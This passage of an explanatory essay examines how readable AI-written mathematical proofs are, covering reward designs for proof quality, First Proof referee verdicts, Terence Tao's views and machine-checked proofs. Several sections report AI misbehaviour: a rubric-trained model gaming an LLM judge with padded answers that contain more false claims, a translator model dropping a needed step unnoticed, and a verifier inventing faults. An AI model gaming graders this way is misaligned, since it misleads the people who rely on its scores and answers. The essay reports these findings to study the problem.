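The trained translator could also leave out a step, as one of Kim and Lee's examples shows. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The solver calculated 3 × 42 = 126 and 42 + 126 = 168. Before training, the translator included both calculations in a wordy list of five steps. After eight rounds, it wrote only two steps, stopped at 126, and then gave the answer as 168. Kim and Lee describe this version as getting "straight to the point", but it omits the addition that answers the question. The faithfulness test can't detect the omission because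 the answer is still 168.

Another difficulty is that the solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and a faithful translation has to support those answers too. Training penalizes the most convincing translations of a wrong answer, but it penalizes below-average ones even more. Readers therefore depend on the verifier to flag wrong answers, and a clearer write-up could make a wrong answer more persuasive. Kim and Lee didn't test the translations on people, so the claim that they are clearer rests on a few samples.

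### Rewarding proof quality

For proofs, the reward has to depend on the argument itself. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) trains a verifier to give a proof 1 if it is correct and "clearly demonstrated", 0.5 if it omits details or has minor errors, and 0 if it has fatal errors or severe omissions. It then uses these scores to train a model to write proofs. The proof-writing model is told to make its solutions "exceptionally comprehensive and easy-to-follow" and to prove any result from a paper that it relies on.

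The model also has to assess its own proof, and the total reward (for output in the right format) is

> reward = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (self-assessment score)

Suppose the verifier gave version A, the one-line integral domain proof, 0.5 for omitting details. If the model accurately reported the omissions, its reward would be 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 1 = 0.62. Versions B and C could both earn 1. The reward therefore favours closing gaps but doesn't penalise the padding in version C. The instructions call for a proof that is easy to follow, but the scoring scale doesn't score this separately or specify a reader.

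Shao and colleagues addressed one way a judge could demand unnecessary detail. Their first verifier could earn full reward for giving the right score, even if it invented faults to justify that score. They trained another model to check whether the faults were real, and made its verdict part of the verifier's reward. This should discourage the verifier from complaining about gaps that aren't there. The average rating of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before.

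The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but Shao and colleagues didn't measure whether its proofs had become easier to read. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) largely adopts their reward design for NVIDIA's Nemotron model, but sets the weight on self-assessment to zero, so only the proof score counts.

*QED-Nano* trained a small model with rubrics that award up to seven points for a proof. An experienced member of the research team reviewed a sample of the model's proofs and found them well structured, explicit and easy to follow, apart from a preference for heavy computation in geometry. Proofs from a competing model, Nomos-1, were more concise and could read elegantly, but hidden mistakes in them were harder to detect.

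Those are one person's impressions, and the rubric reward may not have caused what the reviewer saw. Before reinforcement learning, the team had trained the model to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, partly so that it would pick up a good style. The reviewer found no clear sign that the model had learned to exploit its grader.

Reinforcement learning made outputs longer when the team applied it directly to the original model, but shorter when it followed imitation training. Imitation training had caused a much larger increase, with some outputs running to hundreds of thousands of tokens, often in failed attempts. These lengths include the model's working, so they don't show whether the finished proofs became wordier.

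### When longer answers win

Research in other subjects gives clearer evidence that models learn to get higher scores from a judge by writing longer text. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer open-ended medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and an LLM judge decided which rubric items an answer satisfied.

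With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, three stronger models compared the answers to medical questions before and after training. When they used the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions. When they judged overall quality without it, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average ratings without the rubric changed as follows:

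| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

A likely cause is the way the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of the weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Adding text could therefore raise the reward and would seldom lower it. During training, the answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether rebalancing the rubrics would solve the problem, so the cause isn't certain. Also, models rather than doctors or patients judged the answers' overall quality.

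Training with a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, made the problem worse. In medicine, the share of newly awarded rubric points that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% over training. In about a third of the wrongly credited cases across the study, the judge treated something unstated as if the answer contained it. It inferred a missing claim from context, or accepted a claim without the reason the rubric required. For a proof, this would mean giving credit for a missing step, so a model can learn to add text without adding the step a reader needs.

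Longer answers aren't necessarily padded, however. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), rubric training lengthened the average answer from about 1,900 tokens in law and 2,400 in finance to about 4,900. The authors couldn't tell how much of the extra text was useful. In one unusual case, a small model's health answers shrank from 808 tokens to about one, and its scores fell below their starting level.

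A penalty on length would discourage padding, but it could also encourage the skipped steps that Petrov and colleagues saw when they asked models for shorter proofs. To avoid both problems, the reward has to depend on whether the extra text helps a reader.

### Rewarding what the reader gains

A reward could measure how close a model's explanation is to a reference explanation. *Shaping Explanations* (2025) does this by using a small model to turn both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then comparing the lists. This takes less compute than using an LLM judge and is less superficial than counting shared words. But if an expert wrote the reference, the reward may favour explanations as brief as an expert's.

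*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) rewards explanations for their effect on a student model instead. One part of the reward measures how likely the student is to produce the correct solution after reading the explanation. Used alone, this could favour text that makes the solution more likely without showing how to reach it. The second part therefore measures whether each step makes sense given the question and the student's existing knowledge. The reward resembles transfer utility and has the same weakness as a guide to what human readers will find clear, since different things may be difficult for a model and a person.

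Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much this weakness matters. People read a short post and had to decide whether a person or an AI had written it. They also saw an explanation, which listed features to look for but didn't give a verdict. The researchers collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 people and trained a program to predict how likely a reader was to decide correctly. They then rewarded a language model for explanations that raised this probability:

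> reward = log(predicted chance of a correct decision) − 0.001 × (number of tokens)

A further term discouraged the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. An extra 100 tokens increase the length penalty by 0.1, so they are worthwhile only if they multiply the chance of a correct decision by at least e^0.1, or about 1.105. For example, they would have to raise a 55% chance to about 61%.

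In a randomized test with 1,277 new participants, people made the right decision this often:

| What readers saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| The post without an explanation | 50.2% |
| Explanations from the untrained model | 51.2% |
| Explanations trained on a language model's simulated decisions | 55.2% |
| Explanations trained on human decisions | 63.8% |

Rewarding the model for explanations that people preferred, or for making correct decisions itself, did no better than using simulated readers. The simulated readers were a poor substitute for people. With the explanations used to collect the data, the language model decided correctly 76.4% of the time and people only 51.3%. Shu and colleagues suspect that the model could already recognize AI text, so it didn't need the explanation. A model that has already learned a theorem could similarly mistake an unclear proof for a clear one.

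A second test, in which people guessed a politician's party from a speech, gave a similar result. People were 61.7% accurate with explanations from a model trained on human decisions, compared with 51.2% with explanations from a model that had only been given examples.

But better decisions don't necessarily mean better understanding. When an AI had written the post, 81.4% of the explanations trained on human decisions pointed to features that suggest AI writing, compared with less than 40% for the other methods. Readers may have learned what to look for, or they may have just inferred the answer from the explanation. The researchers could have tested this by asking the same people to judge new posts without any explanation.

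## What mathematicians found when reading AI proofs

In 2026, correct AI proofs began to reach expert mathematicians in large numbers. Unlike most people in rating studies, these readers needed to know whether a theorem was true, and many wanted to use the argument in their own work. But their reports have weaknesses that experiments avoid. Few compare AI and human proofs of the same theorem under the same conditions, and people are more likely to write about a proof that impressed or annoyed them than about an ordinary one.

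First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions have never been published. It largely avoids selective reporting by releasing every solution and referee report, including the failures.

### One verdict for each solution

In June 2026, *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems on ten problems. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The others were harnesses, programs that call a public model many times and have it check its work: ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and one each from UCLA and Princeton. Each system had one attempt and 24 hours, and could write up to 12 pages per problem. Two or three experts then refereed each solution without knowing which system had produced it.

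The referees commented on the exposition but did not grade it separately. They rated each solution essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected, giving the most weight to correctness. A correct, comprehensible solution could not be rated below minor revisions, "however bad the exposition or citations", so bad writing could lower its rating by only one level, and it would still pass.

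Of the 39 solutions, the editors rated 5 essentially flawless and 12 in need of minor revisions. Three needed major revisions, and 19 were rejected. The referees' comments on the writing often don't match these verdicts:

| Field | System | Verdict | Comments on the writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topology | ProofCouncil | Flawless | Among the closest to a mathematician's own writing |
| Lattice theory | UCLA | Flawless | Technical arguments interleaved and unmotivated, so hard to check |
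| Lattice theory | ChatGPT | Flawless | The human strategy without the ideas behind it |
| Computability | ChatGPT | Minor revisions | Perhaps slightly better than typical human writing |
| Computability | UCLA | Minor revisions | So pedantic that the train of thought was hard to follow |
| Topology | UCLA | Minor revisions | Far too long, with a key word never defined |
| Matroids | ChatGPT | Rejected | Generally lucid, but missing the most crucial step |

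ChatGPT's computability proof was the best written of the four on that problem, but it lost a grade for missing citations. The UCLA topology proof was correct and passed, although its referees agreed it did not meet the standard for publication. ChatGPT's rejected matroid proof resembles version D of the integral domain proof, which reads smoothly even at the step it fails to justify.

### Where the detail went

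Mathematicians repeatedly complained that the solutions covered routine steps in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest ones. The UCLA proof in algebraic combinatorics included an explanation that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. ChatGPT's matroid proof covered easy material at length, but its crucial step was a vague paragraph citing standard arguments. In topology, all four solutions gave more detail about standard facts than an expert needs, but left out some less standard arguments. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that models proving Euclid's propositions cite far more foundational items than the human proofs do.

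A gap at a hard step can hide an error. In its solution to a problem about random processes, ChatGPT cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions. ChatGPT had called this the key point. The referees rejected the solution and thought a non-expert would have trouble finding the mistake.

ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of the unnecessary detail. They called for a complete and rigorous proof, with a proof or citation for every intermediate statement, but not for motivation or an overview. In the rejected solutions, the hard steps were probably missing because the model had no proof of them.

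The referees also noticed omissions that a line-by-line check would miss. None of the solutions to the topology problem or a discrete geometry problem had a figure, although mathematicians in those fields expect one. The geometry referees thought readers needed figures to check the constructions effectively.

An overview doesn't necessarily make a proof clearer. ProofCouncil's computability proof included a description of its strategy that one referee called "at best misleading", even though all the technical details were correct. Since no later step depended on the description, someone checking only the logic could have skipped it.

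These comments don't show that models write worse than mathematicians. The anonymous proofs the referees read included no human ones for comparison. Another expert had also reviewed each human solution for clarity and correctness before the test, and some human authors had revised theirs. The AI systems had no chance to respond to a referee.

The refereeing was hard even for experts. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, told Scientific American that grading an AI solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task" (*AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*). Another organizer, Mohammed Abouzaid, called the difficulty of checking the solutions one of the main findings, according to Harvard FAS. Some of the strain may have come from the schedule, since the referees met for only two days and reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more.

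### Separate scores for exposition

The third batch, in October 2026, did score exposition separately. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), about 30 referees gave each solution one score for correctness, one for exposition and one for attribution (credit to earlier work). *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) explains that the correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and that a solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5.

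ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, and GPT-6 Astra, one of the models it calls, solved seven on its own. But First Proof (2026) called exposition "generally weak", and about a third of ProofCouncil's ten responses had negative average scores for it. Only one of the ten was incorrect, so at least two correct solutions must have had negative average scores for exposition.

ProofCouncil's writing was also uneven. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI systems for mathematics, reports that the system received full marks for exposition on four submissions. Experts can find one of its proofs very clear and another poor, and a reader could not predict which from a correctness score.

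Extra computing improved citations as well as correctness. The referees judged the citations adequate in seven of ProofCouncil's solutions and four of GPT-6 Astra's. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra's cost $36. The second batch had no exposition scores, so the two batches can't be compared to see whether the writing has improved.

### When a proof is too polished

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an August 2026 essay based on a public lecture, Terence Tao reports the same uneven detail that the referees did. He adds that AI texts often fail to relate a result to earlier work and often lack an overview that would help readers decide whether the argument is worth reading.

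Tao also argues that a proof can be too polished. When human authors find a step difficult, they often leave signs, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation. Tao calls this "natural friction" and thinks it helps readers by showing them where to slow down. Polishing can make a text "easy to read and hard to learn from", because it removes these signs along with the typos and clumsy sentences, so hard steps look as easy as routine ones.

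Version B of the integral domain proof, the one that suits a student, has a little of this problem. The theorem depends on the sentence "Since R is finite, these outputs are all of R", but nothing marks it as more important than the algebra before it. A teacher might add, "This is the only place where we use finiteness, and the theorem is false without it." Under the earlier test for redundancy, the teacher's addition would count against the proof, because a reader could delete it and still have a reason for every step. A grader who wants to reward such signposts would therefore need to exempt them from that test.

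Tao's main evidence is his own experience. The essay reproduces a page from a 1991 paper by the mathematician Jean Bourgain, covered in notes by a younger and "very frustrated" Tao, who eventually learned to think as Bourgain did and began to seek out his papers. But Tao became one of the world's leading mathematicians, and readers who gave up on the same papers are less likely to write about it. The reading experiments offer some support, since knowledgeable readers sometimes learned more from sparser texts, but those experiments tested missing connections rather than signs of difficulty.

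An author can provide these signs without writing badly. A model could label the steps that people find hard, if it could identify them. The second-batch solutions cover routine steps at length, which gives some reason to doubt that the models could identify the hard ones.

### Seven pages of proof, then two

*Even more on AI and math*, a post on the blog *AI Fails*, gives a first-hand account of reading one of these proofs. In it, a researcher in theoretical computer science describes two open problems they presented at a research program in 2015. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro made only partial progress when the researcher tried it. A colleague, Ryan O'Donnell, then gave it one of the problems and suggested that it first try to prove the problem NP-hard, which roughly means that no fast method is likely to solve every case. It found a proof in nearly an hour.

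The proof was more than seven pages long and "superficially" well written, but the researcher struggled to see the intuition behind it or remember all the notation at once, even though it was in their own field. The two colleagues asked the AI to look for faults, including by testing many examples, and it found none. The researcher still didn't properly understand the proof but came to believe it was correct, mainly because of these checks.

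The researcher decided it would be easier to prove the result from scratch. The new proof took two pages with wider margins and established something slightly stronger. ChatGPT then helped improve it by pointing out places that needed more precision.

The two-page proof shows that the theorem didn't require seven difficult pages. It also shows a limit of the compressibility ratio, which measures how much an editor can cut without changing the argument. The researcher complained mainly about the argument itself, in which the model seemed to keep working through complications where most people would have looked for a simpler approach. An editor who had to preserve that argument could not have produced the shorter proof.

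The researcher acknowledges that the comparison is still unfair in one respect, because people usually find their own proofs easier to remember. The researcher also already knew the answer from the AI proof, and may have gained some useful intuition from reading it. A third person who read both proofs could judge whether the short one is easier to follow.

### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

In the most extreme case, a proof was known to be correct before anyone had a readable account of it. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function that determines how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. The Understanding AI article *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes the release. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language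 for computer-checked proofs, with no paper that people could read. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day.

A 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would fill 340,000 pages at 50 lines to a page. Someone who wants to know whether the hypothesis is true doesn't need to read them, because the computer checks the steps. People mainly need to confirm that the formal statement means what it should, and that statement takes only a few lines of Lean. But someone who wants to know why the hypothesis is true has to find the ideas somewhere in those pages.

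A version with 76,000 lines followed on November 25. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes computer checks that confirmed both versions. The second version is about 224 times shorter than the first but would still fill about 1,500 pages. Cutting lines doesn't necessarily make a formal proof clearer, because one way to shorten it is to replace several explicit steps with a single command that has the computer find them.

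OpenAI released its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, in a more conventional form. *From Solvers to Research* describes a 166-page manuscript accompanied by a Lean version. A reader can look for the ideas in the manuscript and leave the checking to Lean, if both contain the same argument.

### Adding the explanation afterwards

If a computer can guarantee that a proof is correct, it may seem reasonable to leave the explanation until later, when a person or a model could rewrite the argument for the readers who need it. The translator models described earlier follow this approach, with one model solving a problem and another presenting the solution.

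For the mathematics book *Stratonovich Waves Driven by Space-Time Gaussian Noise* (2026), a GPT model rewrote already reviewed proofs to make them easier to follow. The new text then went through another reading, because a rewrite can introduce mistakes that the original didn't have.

The book also has a Lean companion, in which a Claude model describes the formal proofs and refers to lines in the book. Once the book's text was final, GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the updated references and found seven major and two minor faults in the companion's descriptions and the line ranges they quoted. After a round of corrections, a second review found two more major faults, because two of the corrections had not been made everywhere they were needed. The third review found only one minor fault.

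The faults were in the text around the formal proofs, and Lean doesn't check that text. More may remain, since the first review covered only a sample of the references and the other two covered only the corrections. Rechecking the text was not a great burden in this case, since the three reviews took about 25 minutes in total.

The Danus project had a similar problem in July 2026. Errors entered when the project compressed verified facts into readable prose, so it checked the finished text again. It may still be possible to add clarity afterwards, but verifying the facts doesn't guarantee that the prose is correct. The misleading overview in ProofCouncil's computability proof shows that even a correct proof can come with a wrong explanation.

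Some proofs may also need more than a rewrite. One referee in First Proof's second batch estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to fix ProofCouncil's solution to a problem about von Neumann algebras, although its approach was correct. Some of that time would go to filling mathematical gaps rather than improving the exposition. The researcher with the seven-page proof got a clear version only by finding a different argument.

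A rewrite is therefore most likely to help when the argument is already simple but the text makes it hard to follow. For instance, the rewriter could restore the idea behind ChatGPT's lattice theory proof because the proof follows the same general strategy as the human solution. A faithful rewrite will keep any needless complication in the original argument.

### What a proof is worth before anyone understands it

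Mathematicians also disagree about how much a proof is worth if nobody can explain it. Tao suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, correct and properly attributed expert-level talk about it. Under this rule, even a computer-verified proof, such as one released as 17 million lines of Lean, is incomplete until someone can give that talk.

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede and the mathematician David Bessis also hold that a proof must bring understanding. Tao cites Bessis's essay on the "theorem economy" for the view that mathematics should stop rewarding mathematicians mainly for producing proofs. Tao's own reason is partly practical. Many applications become possible only after mathematicians have absorbed a theory, restated it in its natural form and connected it to others, and producing a list of verified theorems doesn't accomplish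 this.

The reply is that people can use a verified result while they wait for the explanation. Miller's test for prime numbers is a good example. To decide whether a number n is prime, the test tries every base up to

> 2 × (ln n)²

For a 100-digit number, that is at most about 106,000 bases. The guarantee that this many is enough depends on a generalized form of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge's proof also establishes. Anyone can now rely on the guarantee without reading a line of the proof. (Another method could already identify primes quickly without assuming any unproved hypothesis, so the practical gain is small.)

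The mathematician András Juhász defends a similar position in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). Juhász wants people to remain able to understand and explore mathematics, but sees no reason to keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. Juhász thinks the aim should be to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether the discoveries come from people, AI or both. Juhász therefore doesn't make understanding a condition for welcoming a result.

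These positions are partly about different uses of a proof. Miller's test requires only that the theorem be true, while someone who wants to prove a new theorem may need the method. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses the second use in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), when writing about a large collection of AI results that OpenAI released in October 2026. He has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas could do many new things with them, some practical. He takes this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are content to let AI models do the understanding and applying as well.

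The argument for using results first also works only if they are verified. OpenAI's collection had 719 manuscripts grouped into 372 families of results, and Lean covered only some of the statements. On October 7, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because they shared a sign error that invalidated a construction they relied on. If no computer has checked a manuscript, readers have to follow its argument to find out whether it is true, so they need the explanation before they use the result.

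It is also uncertain whether readable explanations will follow. Most results in the collection took an average of three hours of the model's computing time. The researcher who replaced the seven-page proof fell behind on other work while writing one readable version, and doubts that there are enough people to do the same for large numbers of AI proofs. Tao expects verified proofs to accumulate faster than readable accounts of them. He wants mathematicians to give more credit for exposition and refereeing, and less for being first to solve a problem.

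A public register of AI work on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős gives a rough idea of the imbalance. By the end of June 2026, it listed computer-checked versions of proofs or results for 184 problems, and AI help with rewriting or exposition for only nine. Contributors may be less likely to record a rewrite, and the register doesn't count explanations that people wrote without AI.
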